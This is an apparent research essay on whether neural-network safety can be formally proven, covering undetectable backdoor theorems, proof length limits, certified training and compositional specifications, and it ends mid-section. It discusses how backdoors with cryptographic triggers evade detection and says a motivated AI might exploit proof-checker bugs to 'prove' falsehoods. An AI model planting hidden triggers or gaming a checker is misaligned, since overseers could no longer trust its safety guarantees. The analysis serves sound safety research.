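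Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When recovering the rule meant solving a cryptographic problem, neither rose above chance.

This makes a model unlikely to learn a cryptographic trigger from ordinary examples. The white-box backdoor is also unlikely to arise by chance, because random numbers drawn without tampering almost never contain the required pattern once the network is wide enough. No case of either seems to have been reported.

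But a behaviour doesn't have to be cryptographic to be hard to find. Kaneko's defender needs examples of the trigger, and a developer who doesn't suspect a problem has none. The theorem is also about reconstructing a rule, not noticing that one exists. It has little bearing on behaviour that emerges as a by-product of training, because repeating the training would only reproduce the same unknown behaviour. Developers could make the problem worse by training away every fault a particular detector finds, since the faults it misses would remain.

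### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, but said that the US government's new post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share these weaknesses.

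A weakness in the cryptography behind a backdoor would help the defender. But the black-box theorem assumes only that some one-way function exists, so an attacker could replace a broken signature scheme with a sound one. The announced weaknesses would undermine the theorem only if they extended to all one-way functions, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they do.

The white-box backdoor for cosine units depends on lattices, and Anthropic published separate results on lattices in November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, explains that the new quantum attack exploits the algebraic structure of certain lattices. Even for the smallest standard key sizes, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*,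 also concludes that lattice-based cryptography remains unbroken. The backdoor's security rests on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers Anthropic's other findings evidence that these lattices are secure.

The ReLU backdoor depends on planted cliques. In a random graph with a million points, where each pair has an edge with probability ½, chance alone produces cliques of fewer than 40 points. Fast methods can find a planted clique of about 1,000 points, the square root of a million. No polynomial-time method is known for planted cliques well below that size, as *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't change this, because searching through small groups of points already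 takes only about n^(log n) steps, far fewer than the new 3-SAT algorithm would need. In November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) still based encryption on a strong form of the assumption that no such method exists.

Christiano and colleagues' result on general circuits is harder to assess. The 2021 obfuscation construction they cite relies partly on elliptic curves, an older kind of cryptography that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. Until the companies name the systems they found weaknesses in, outsiders can't tell whether that construction is affected.

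## Can AI-found proofs get around limits on proof length?

Tegmark and Omohundro want a powerful AI system to search for safety proofs and a simple program to check them. This could make proofs much easier to find, because the AI system can guess freely and the checker will catch its mistakes, but it doesn't make them shorter. The checker has to read the whole proof, and if the shortest one has 2¹⁰⁰ steps, no AI system can write it down.

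### The Cook–Reckhow theorem

In 1979, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved that NP = coNP exactly when some proof system has a polynomial-length proof of every tautology. A tautology is a logical formula that is true under every assignment of truth values to its variables. A proof system here is any fixed polynomial-time procedure for checking proofs that accepts some proof of every tautology and no proof of anything else. Fleming (2021) takes this theorem as the starting point of proof complexity in *The Proof Complexity of Integer Programming*.

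Both directions follow almost directly from the definitions. If such a system exists, its proofs are short evidence that a formula is a tautology. Recognizing tautologies, which is coNP-complete, is then in NP, so NP = coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every tautology has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and the checking procedure is the proof system.

Verifying ReLU networks is also coNP-complete, so the theorem carries over to them. If NP ≠ coNP, then in every proof system some safe networks have no short proof of safety. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) notes that a method for producing polynomial-size proofs for all safe networks would show that NP = coNP. The theorem applies no matter who finds the proof, even a superhuman prover. It also applies to proofs in Lean, as long as the checker's computing steps count towards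 the length.

Like the hardness theorems, this one concerns infinite families rather than any particular network. "No short proof" means that proof lengths in such a family outgrow every polynomial. Any single safe network has a one-line proof in a system that includes the network's safety as an axiom, but justifying that axiom is the same problem as proving the network safe.

### What a prover can gain by changing systems

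The same fact can require an enormous proof in one proof system and a short one in another. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle: if n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes, at least two pigeons share a hole. Stated as a logic problem, it uses variables pᵢⱼ, where pᵢⱼ is true if pigeon i sits in hole j. The clauses require that every pigeon has a hole and that no two pigeons share one, and the task is to prove that the clauses can't all be true at once.

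Resolution, the system that captures the reasoning of practical SAT solvers, has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". In 1985, Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle must grow exponentially with the number of pigeonholes. More powerful logical systems also need exponentially long proofs of it if every line must be a formula of some fixed depth. Krajíček (2026) notes in *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems…* that systems able to count do not need such long proofs.

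The short proof treats true as 1 and false as 0 and adds up the variables. Each pigeon has at least one hole, so the total is at least n + 1. Each hole has at most one pigeon, so the total is at most n, which is a contradiction. Cutting planes, a proof system that adds linear inequalities and rounds the results to whole numbers, can carry out this argument in polynomially many steps. For example, if no two of three pigeons can share a hole, the inequalities x + y ≤ 1, x + z ≤ 1 and y + z ≤ 1 add up to 2x + 2y + 2z ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≤ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, it is at most 1.

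Something similar happens with neural networks. Suppose the graph behind a cut network consists of 20 separate triangles. The largest cut contains two edges of each triangle, so the network's output never exceeds 40, but bounding each edge separately gives 60. If a branch-and-bound tool splits only on whether units are on or off and bounds the undecided units one at a time, its bound for a triangle stays at 3 until it fixes the order of that triangle's three inputs. Even then the triangle can contribute 2, so the tool can prove the limit of 40 only in cases that fix the order in all 20 triangles. Three numbers have six possible orders, so the tool needs at least 6²⁰ cases, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A proof system with lemmas can prove once that a triangle contributes at most 2, then add up 20 copies of that result.

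An AI prover that noticed the triangles could find this argument, and would then do much better than the standard tool. Finding a proof is hard in general, even when a short one exists. Fleming cites a method that finds any resolution proof of s steps in time 2^(O(√(n log s))), where n is the number of variables. For 10,000 variables and a proof of a million steps, that is about 2⁴⁴⁷ operations, ignoring constants. In 2019, Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that unless P = NP, no method can always find resolution proofs in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. An AI system that recognises patterns might still find proofs that quickly in the cases people care about.

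Nobody knows how much a prover can gain from ever stronger proof systems. Random formulas are the main candidates for statements that are hard in every system. For example, a large random 3-SAT formula with ten clauses per variable almost certainly has no solution, but there seems to be no reason for this that a short proof could use. Researchers conjecture that random formulas have no short refutations in any proof system, and Fleming confirmed this for cutting planes. As of October 2026, nobody had proved a comparable bound for any formulas in Frege systems, which formalise ordinary textbook logic.

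A better AI prover can also show that short proofs do not exist, and AI systems are now helping to prove such bounds. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (Conneryd, 2026) shows that certain random formulas have no polynomial-length refutations in a proof system whose lines are very shallow formulas that may count modulo a prime number. Two OpenAI models came up with most of the proof. It builds on two other recent AI-assisted papers, one of which gave the first exponential lower bound on proof length for a version of resolution that can also handle odd and even sums.

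### What AI has proved so far

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP followed three days later, also with Lean versions. Aaronson explains that Anthropic's proof shows that algebraic circuits for the permanent, a relative of the determinant, must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

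This is strong evidence that AI can make proofs easier to find, since mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. It also shows that a computer can check very long proofs that no person has read in full. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas for themselves, but a safety certificate can be used before anyone has done that.

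Tegmark and Omohundro's point that even a hostile system cannot prove a falsehood holds only if the proof checker has no bugs that allow false proofs. Lean has had bugs in its kernel, the small program that does the final checking, and some allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining problems to "prove" something false, although he sees no sign that this has happened. By his count, no AI result with a Lean certificate has had to be retracted, while several without one have.

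These successes are much weaker evidence about proof length, because mathematicians don't choose their problems at random. They work on statements that fit into a few lines, connect to other results and seem to be true for a reason. A claim that a particular model is safe contains the model's weights, which could be a trillion numbers produced by training. Nobody chose those numbers to make the claim easy to prove. Published successes are also a biased sample, since a statement without a feasible proof never appears among them.

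Even within mathematics, a short statement can have a huge proof. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Their proof took up about 200 terabytes and consisted almost entirely of case distinctions. It may well be possible to find a shorter proof, but nothing guarantees that.

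Training gives networks regularities that random formulas lack, and a proof could use these. A model's size is also not an obstacle in itself. A proof that mentioned each of a trillion weights once would be long but manageable, since a computer already reads all the weights of a standard model to produce a single token. The difficulty is that the weights can interact in so many ways across different inputs. We can't work out from general theorems how long this makes the proofs, so proofs about actual networks are better evidence.

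### The certificates that verifiers produce

Users can check a counterexample themselves, but when a verifier reports that a network is safe, they have usually had to trust the verifier, which may contain bugs or make rounding errors. In 2022, Isac and colleagues modified a verifier called Marabou to produce a certificate that users can check for every "safe" verdict.

The certificate follows the tree of cases that the verifier explored. Within one case, every unit that matters is decided or bounded, so all the conditions are linear. By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. The list of weights is called a Farkas vector.

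The two-unit network with the limit 1.5 is a small example. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, a violation would need x₁ − x₂ > 1.5, while the input set requires −x₁ ≥ −1 and x₂ ≥ 0. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 > 0.5, so the Farkas vector is (1, 1, 1). The other case works the same way with the inputs exchanged. The whole certificate is one split and two lists of three numbers. A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that each sum is a contradiction.

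Each case has a short certificate, even in a large network. Gokavarapu (2025) shows in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that if the linear conditions involve d variables, a Farkas vector with at most d + 1 non-zero entries is always enough to certify a case. The length of the full certificate therefore depends mainly on the number of cases, which can be exponential in the number of units.

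Isac and colleagues tested their method on the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each of which has 300 hidden units. Marabou proved 113 properties, and the certificates contained more than 1.46 million final cases, or about 13,000 per property. Writing the certificates added 5.7 percent to the running time on average. The checker rejected 77 of these cases, probably because of rounding errors. A slower, more precise solver confirmed each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, so the verdicts were right although parts of the proofs were wrong.

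Marabou also records lemmas, which are tighter bounds it derives as it runs, and many of them turn out to be useless. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, work backwards from each contradiction and delete every lemma it doesn't depend on. They then look for lemmas that a contradiction uses but doesn't need. For example, if a weighted sum must be below zero and comes out at −2, the proof is still valid without a lemma that contributes −1.

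For ACAS Xu, this reduced the average certificate from about 302,000 vectors to 53,000 and the average checking time from 66 seconds to 8. Across six sets of problems, the best method made proofs 37 to 82 percent shorter. The savings also made more proofs possible. On 180 ACAS Xu problems with 16 gigabytes of memory, the original version of Marabou proved 82 and ran out of memory on 57. A version that deleted unused lemmas as it ran proved 107 and never ran out of memory.

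Still, 53,000 vectors is a lot for a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units. The properties may have shorter proofs, because the method only deletes parts of a proof that branch and bound has already found. It can't produce a different argument, like the one that handles a triangle once and reuses the result. An AI prover could look for such arguments, and ACAS Xu would be a good place to test whether they exist.

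The most trustworthy checks can also take longer than the search for a proof, at least for now. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes a checker for Marabou's certificates that is formally proven never to accept a false one. They ran it on 456 certificates for networks with 32 or 137 ReLU units. Marabou had needed about 5.5 seconds to solve each problem, and an ordinary checker confirmed the certificates in 0.03 seconds or less. The proven checker took about 25 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to exact arithmetic and to data structures that make the program easier to prove correct. Faster code could probably recover much of the lost time.

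### Shorter proofs through understanding

Mechanistic interpretability means working out, from a trained network's weights, the algorithm it has learned. Researchers who know that algorithm can treat many inputs alike in a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to name the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, few enough to check them all for comparison.

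The proofs give a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all these inputs, so the model may make some errors, but the bound is certain. Gross and colleagues found that the models pay much more attention to larger numbers and then copy whatever they attend to. The researchers turned this explanation into 102 ways of constructing a proof. The table shows results for three of them, averaged over the models. "Unexplained dimensions" are the free parameters that the proof still has to treat as arbitrary.

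| Proof | Computing steps | Unexplained dimensions | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Check simplified inputs only | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers together as well | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If a model is right on certain simplified sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. The proof therefore has to consider on the order of 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴. This reduction and the reuse of intermediate results make the second proof about four million times shorter than the first.

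The third proof groups together all values of the remaining number that are well below the largest and assumes the worst about them, instead of checking each one. To save more work, it bounds some parts of the model separately, although their worst cases may not occur together. It is another 16 times shorter but certifies only 70 percent. At this length, the result depends heavily on how carefully the proof combines its worst cases, and it falls to 35 percent without one trick for adding two uncertain quantities.

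Even the second proof's bound is very loose for a safety claim. The models err on about 0.08 percent of inputs, but the proof can only guarantee an error rate below 4.7 percent, nearly 60 times as high. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and similar proposals would need far smaller bounds on failure.

Gross and colleagues identify what they call structureless noise as a key obstacle to shorter proofs. How much attention each number receives depends on a product of several matrices, each close to a simple one. When they approximated the matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combine in the worst way, the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. In the actual models, the errors mostly don't build up. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for this that a human could understand. If they are right, some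 facts about trained networks are true for no simple reason, and one would expect proofs of those facts to be long.

Later work extended the method to other small models, networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, and again found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations by how tight a bound each supports and how little computation that bound requires.

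In all these cases, people had to construct a new proof for each model and task, which is the kind of work that AI could take over. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network trained to describe a model's internal activity at many layers as a combination of a limited number of features. The recipe goes through the layers one at a time and bounds how much the crosscoder's description can differ from what the model computes.

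The error bound at each layer is the previous bound multiplied by the most that the layer can amplify an error, plus any new error the layer adds. The bound grows quickly: if each of 12 layers could double an error, an initial error of 0.001 could reach about 4, even with no new errors. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, this method gave usable bounds within a single layer but no meaningful bound for the whole model.

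Much of the new error comes from features that interact inside the same unit. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for about 30 percent of the total feature strength at a typical unit. A training penalty on interactions raised this to 80 percent but made the description of the model's activity about 20 percent less accurate. The penalty makes each layer easier to bound, but the bounds for the full model remained too loose to certify anything. A capable AI system could apply this method to many models and look for better explanations of each. It would still have to account for the errors each explanation leaves, and so far doing so has made the proofs either long or uninformative.

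## Can a model be trained so that its safety is easy to prove?

A developer can train for a network whose safety proof is short enough to find, instead of trying to prove the safety of a finished network with whatever structure training left in it.

A small change to a model's design can sometimes make its safety easy to prove. Proving that a cut network f never exceeds a limit t is coNP-hard in general. But if one ReLU unit is added so that the output becomes t − ReLU(t − f(x)), the output can never exceed t, because a ReLU is never negative. This proof doesn't depend on f, and the output is unchanged wherever f(x) was already at most t.

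A final unit can enforce only a fixed cap on the output. Robustness requires the model to give the right label to every slightly altered version of a picture, and a final unit can't ensure that without information about what the original picture showed. For such properties, researchers instead change how the model is trained.

### Penalties for undecided units

Branch and bound splits only on undecided units, and each one fewer halves the worst-case number of cases, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out.

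Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to have fewer undecided units. For each unit, they computed a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its weighted sum over all allowed changes to a training image, and added the penalty −tanh(1 + u·l) to the training loss. The penalty is close to −1 when l and u have the same sign, which means the unit is decided, and can rise towards 1 when their signs differ, because u·l is then negative. They also pushed small weights to zero, which leaves the solver with fewer variables.

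They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, allowing each grey value to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They started with adversarial training, which trains a network on the most damaging altered pictures an attack can find. Given an hour per picture, a verifier could prove robustness for only 19 percent of the pictures they tried. Removing small weights raised this to 89 percent, at an average of 12 seconds per picture. Adding the penalty raised it to 94 percent and cut the average time to half a second.

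Larger networks and larger changes need more than this. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) rewards a network for keeping its units in the same state on a picture and on the nearby picture where they differ most. On an MNIST network with 1.9 million parameters trained this way, α,β-CROWN proved 46 percent of the properties for changes of up to 0.2. It proved at most 2.3 percent for networks trained with three older methods, including the 2018 penalty. Accuracy on unaltered digits was about 99 percent for all four networks. For changes of up to 0.3, α,β-CROWN proved nothing within two minutes for any of them, even though more than half the units in Liu and colleagues' network were decided.

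### Training on a bound

Certified training computes an upper bound on the worst loss that any allowed change to a picture can cause, and adjusts the network's weights to lower that bound. Once the bound is low enough, it proves that the network is robust on that example. Adversarial training may underestimate the worst loss because it can miss the worst altered picture.

The usual way to compute it is interval bound propagation, the range-tracking method from the two-unit example, with each range stored as a centre and a radius. For a weighted sum, the method multiplies the centres by the weights and the radii by the weights' absolute values, and adds up each set of results. It then applies the ReLU to both ends of the resulting interval. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods of certified training build on this procedure.

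Take the two-layer network

y = ReLU(x₁ + a·x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − a·x₂) − 1

where a is a weight between 0 and 1 that training can change. Suppose that y should be positive for the input (1, 0) and for all inputs whose coordinates differ from it by at most 0.3. Both units are on for all these inputs, so the terms with x₂ cancel and y = 2x₁ − 1. This is at least 0.4 for every a, so the network is robust.

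Interval bounds don't capture the cancellation. Since x₁ is at least 0.7 and a·x₂ lies between −0.3a and 0.3a, each unit's output is at least 0.7 − 0.3a. The lower bound on y is therefore 0.4 − 0.6a. For a = 1 it is −0.2, which is too low to prove that y is positive. Ordinary training on this example doesn't change a, because a doesn't affect the output here. Certified training lowers a, because that raises the bound. The bound is positive when a is below 2/3, and exact when a = 0.

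Training a network to be easier to certify can reduce its accuracy. Say y should also be positive for a second example, (0.2, 1). If a is at most 0.2, y is −0.6 there. If a is above 0.2, only the first unit is on and y = a − 0.8, so a has to be greater than 0.8. No value of a gets this example right and also lets intervals certify the first one, even though a = 0.9 is correct on both and robust around the first. A larger network could meet both requirements, but it would need the extra units only for the proof.

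Surprisingly, interval bounds work better in training than tighter bounds do. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to interval bounds changing more smoothly as the weights change. The leading methods now train on a mixture of the interval bound and the loss under attack, then verify the finished network with branch and bound.

De Palma also compared two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, allowing changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. One network had only adversarial training. It labelled 88 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 73 percent, but a verifier with ten minutes per picture could certify only 1.2 percent of the 500 pictures tried. The other had certified training and also learned to imitate the first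 network's internal features. It labelled 82 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and withstood the attacks on 71 percent, and the verifier certified 64 percent. The two networks are about equally robust in practice, so most of the difference in what the verifier could certify comes from how they were trained.

### Lipschitz networks

A network is 1-Lipschitz if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than that distance. Suppose the sign of the output decides between two labels, and the output for some picture is 0.5. No change to the picture smaller than 0.5 can alter the label. Certifying this takes one run of the network and one comparison, however many units the network has.

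Multiplying the maximum amplification of each layer gives a bound on how much a network can amplify a change to its input, but for ordinary deep networks this bound is usually too large to be useful. Lipschitz architectures keep this bound small by using operations that preserve lengths, chiefly orthogonal matrices, which represent rotations and reflections.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to 2 billion parameters, apparently the largest network yet trained for certified robustness. Many earlier methods reconstructed each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every step, which is slow. LipNeXt instead applies a small rotation to the existing matrix, approximates that rotation with a few matrix multiplications, and corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the training data. It combines information from neighbouring parts of a picture by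 shifting some features by one position. Hu and colleagues proved that, apart from a change of sign, such shifts are the only single-channel convolutions that preserve lengths exactly.

### The best results so far

The table lists results by De Palma, who limits the change to each colour value, and by Hu and colleagues, who limit the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values). ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed change alters the label.

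| Pictures | Allowed change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per colour value | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 per colour value | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | total length 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | total length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | total length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

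The two kinds of limit are not comparable. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a limit of 36/255 on the total length of the change allows one value to change by 36 steps or all of them to change by about 0.65 of a step each. The 92.7 percent result also required 512 million parameters and extra AI-generated training pictures.

Networks trained to be verifiable are much less accurate than ordinary networks, which label more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures and about 90 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly. Some of that loss comes from making the network robust rather than from making it verifiable, since adversarial training also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, De Palma's comparison suggests that making the network verifiable lowered accuracy by about another seven percentage points.

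Published results may also be too optimistic. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test pictures. When they chose the settings on separate pictures, the results were almost always worse. They also found that progress on larger changes has stalled. For changes of 8/255, the basic interval method from 2018 still reaches 35.4 percent certified accuracy with well-chosen settings, slightly more than the newer method in the table.

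Verification still takes a long time, even for these networks. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours checking one method's best CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, but a limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and led to the same choice of networks. They therefore recommend training networks to be quick to verify rather than spending ever more time on the last few proofs.

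### Do easy bounds limit what a network can express?

Interval arithmetic itself may cause some of the lost accuracy. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers points on a line, spaced 2 apart, with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can classify any number of these points robustly. But once there are nine points, interval arithmetic cannot prove, for any such network, that everything within 0.5 of each point is classified correctly. If the guarantees must extend right up to the border between neighbouring regions, three points are enough to make an interval proof impossible for networks of any depth.

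*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) proves that for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, some network approximates the function and has interval bounds accurate to within that tolerance. This is compatible with the three-point theorem because a fixed tolerance leaves a small gap near the border, while the three-point theorem allows none. If a robust classifier leaves any room between its classes, some network for the same task can be certified with interval bounds.

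However, that network may be impractically large. The network Wang and colleagues construct grows exponentially, and they showed that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient procedure can build such a network for every function. This may explain part of the gap in accuracy, but the theorem doesn't establish how large such a network must be to recognise photographs.

### From pictures to language

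LipNeXt has as many parameters as a small language model, but it isn't a transformer. Hu and colleagues left out attention because it has no simple limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input. Verification methods have had trouble with other components too. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certified robustness means for security, notes that interval methods were restricted to a few types of network until very recently. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), on networks that encode data for transmission, reports that the standard tools lacked built-in support for two components it needed.

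Research on text models has begun with small changes to a document. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) computes interval bounds for models such as Mamba, which process text one token at a time, when synonyms may replace some words. The certificates tend to weaken as the text gets longer.

Even a good method of this type would leave most prompts uncovered. Certified training lowers a bound that holds over a neighbourhood of each training example, and a certificate for a new input covers only that input's neighbourhood. A harmful request in entirely new words lies outside every neighbourhood that the developer trained on. A Lipschitz network could compute a fresh certificate for each request, but this would show only that similar requests get the same treatment, even if that treatment is harmful.

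### Turning a network into a program

A developer can also train a simpler model to imitate the network and deploy that instead. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that plays a game or controls a machine. During training, the tree chooses the moves, and the network supplies the move it would have made in each situation. Situations where a mistake would do more harm get more weight. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of inputs and prescribes one action, so a solver can check the leaves one by one.

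"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" trained decision trees to imitate neural networks, then proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The trees performed as well as the networks. A tree doesn't have to match its network exactly, because only the tree is deployed, and the proof will fail if the tree has learned a dangerous move.

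Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to turn what neural networks have learned into verified code would apply the same idea to far more capable systems. But Pong and pole balancing involve only a handful of input numbers, and a rule for succeeding at either fits into a few lines. A decision tree that reads raw text would need an enormous number of leaves, and nobody seems to have extracted a program with the general abilities of a language model. For now, the approach suits narrow controllers, whose tasks may require only a simple program.

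### Does capability itself force hardness?

One objection is that some networks are easy to verify because they are weak, so any sufficiently capable model will be hard to verify. The lower accuracy of certified networks fits this view, but the results as networks grow fit it less well. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of parameters about sixteenfold, clean accuracy on a 400-class part of ImageNet rose from 40.5 to 51.7 percent, and certified accuracy for changes of total length up to 1 rose from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. The share of correct answers that came with a certificate stayed almost the same, at 57 and 58 percent.

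To prove the pessimist's claim, someone would have to name a task and a safety property, and show that every network good enough at the task is hard to verify for that property, no matter how its developer trained it. The usual hardness proofs don't do this, because the theorist chooses the network. The result on interval approximation by Wang and colleagues comes closer, since it concerns every way of building a network with accurate bounds for a given function. But it covers all functions, including artificial ones that encode logical formulas, and a useful model doesn't have to compute those. Nobody appears to have proved the claim for a realistic task and safety property.

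Some artificial properties are hard to verify however the model is designed or trained. Suppose a model can correctly evaluate any logical formula in its prompt, and the specification requires that it never answer "true" for one particular formula, whatever values the prompt gives the variables. Any such model meets the specification exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast, sound and complete verifier for such specifications would also solve 3-SAT quickly. But this guarantee is really about the formula, and it would be of little use to anyone worried about the model's safety.

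By contrast, the extra unit that caps an output provides a guarantee that holds however capable the rest of the network is. Whether capability makes verification hard therefore depends on the property being proved. A ban on working instructions for making nerve agents may be closer to the formula example, because whether the instructions work is a question of chemistry that a capable model might answer for itself. A developer could choose a stricter rule that is easier to prove, such as allowing only answers from an approved list, but the model would be much less useful.

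## Does splitting the specification make verification tractable?

When a safety claim is too hard to prove, a developer can weaken it or split it into parts. A weaker claim might cover small changes to one photograph instead of all photographs, or a controller with five inputs instead of a model that reads text. To split the claim, the developer writes a contract for each component of the system, proves each contract separately, and then proves that the contracts together imply the original claim. Splitting preserves the original guarantee, but it saves work only if the components affect one another in limited ways.

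### Pairs and triangles

Splitting the specification works for the networks that add up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph when the graph consists of separate pairs of points. Suppose there are k pairs, and the specification is that the output never exceeds k. A tool that splits the whole network into cases, according to which input in each pair is larger, ends up with 2ᵏ cases. A proof that handles one pair at a time needs two cases to show that each pair contributes at most 1, so it needs 2k cases in total, and adding up the results gives the limit of k. For k = 40, that is 80 cases instead of about 1.1 trillion.

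For a triangle, by contrast, proofs about single edges can establish a limit of 3 but not the true maximum of 2. Sharper proofs about single edges can't help, because each edge can contribute 1. The pairs and the triangle consist of the same simple parts, so the hardness of the largest-cut problem must come from how the parts are coupled, which here is through the inputs that the edges share.

Treating the whole triangle as one component solves the problem, but a larger group of interconnected points needs a larger component. How many steps a split saves depends on how many inputs the components share. Suppose a graph of 57 points has two halves of 30 points each, with three points in both. The maximum occurs where every input is 0 or 1, so trying all combinations takes 2⁵⁷ steps, or about 10¹⁷. Fixing the three shared inputs in each of the eight possible ways and finding the largest contribution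 of each half separately takes 8 × 2 × 2²⁷ steps, about two billion. This gives each half eight contracts of the form "if the shared inputs have these values, this half adds at most so much".

Each additional shared point doubles the length of the list of contracts. In a large random graph with three edges at every point, any division into halves almost certainly leaves a number of shared points proportional to the size of the graph, so the list is itself exponentially long.

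### A small region can be as hard as a large one

Shrinking the set of inputs doesn't remove the worst-case hardness either. Dividing every input of a cut network by 1,000 also divides its output by 1,000. The output therefore stays below 0.001 · t for inputs between 0 and 0.001 exactly when it stays below t for inputs between 0 and 1. A fast, sound and complete verifier for tiny input ranges could check the full range just as fast, so proving robustness around a single input is coNP-hard too.

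But this box is especially hard because it contains points where all the inputs are equal, which puts every unit on the verge of switching. Most small boxes are much easier. Suppose the three inputs of the triangle network start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and may each change by up to 0.1. Their order can't change, so each unit stays either on or off throughout the box, and the output is 2(x₃ − x₁), which is at most 1.6. Proofs of robustness around photographs often succeed for a similar reason.

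The more serious objection is that covering the whole input space can take far too many small regions. Dividing the range of each input into ten intervals gives 100,000 boxes for five inputs, which is manageable. Covering the space of CIFAR-10 pictures takes more than 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ boxes if each box allows every colour value to move by one step up or down. Realistic pictures fill only a minute part of this space, but nobody can define that part precisely enough for a proof to cover it.

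Fixing the number of inputs, as in the polynomial-time case that Froese and colleagues describe, helps verification more than shrinking the input ranges. Small aircraft controllers fit this case. Marzari points out in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* that most verification methods still deal with bounded input ranges or small perturbations, while real applications need more meaningful properties verified.

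### How contracts combine

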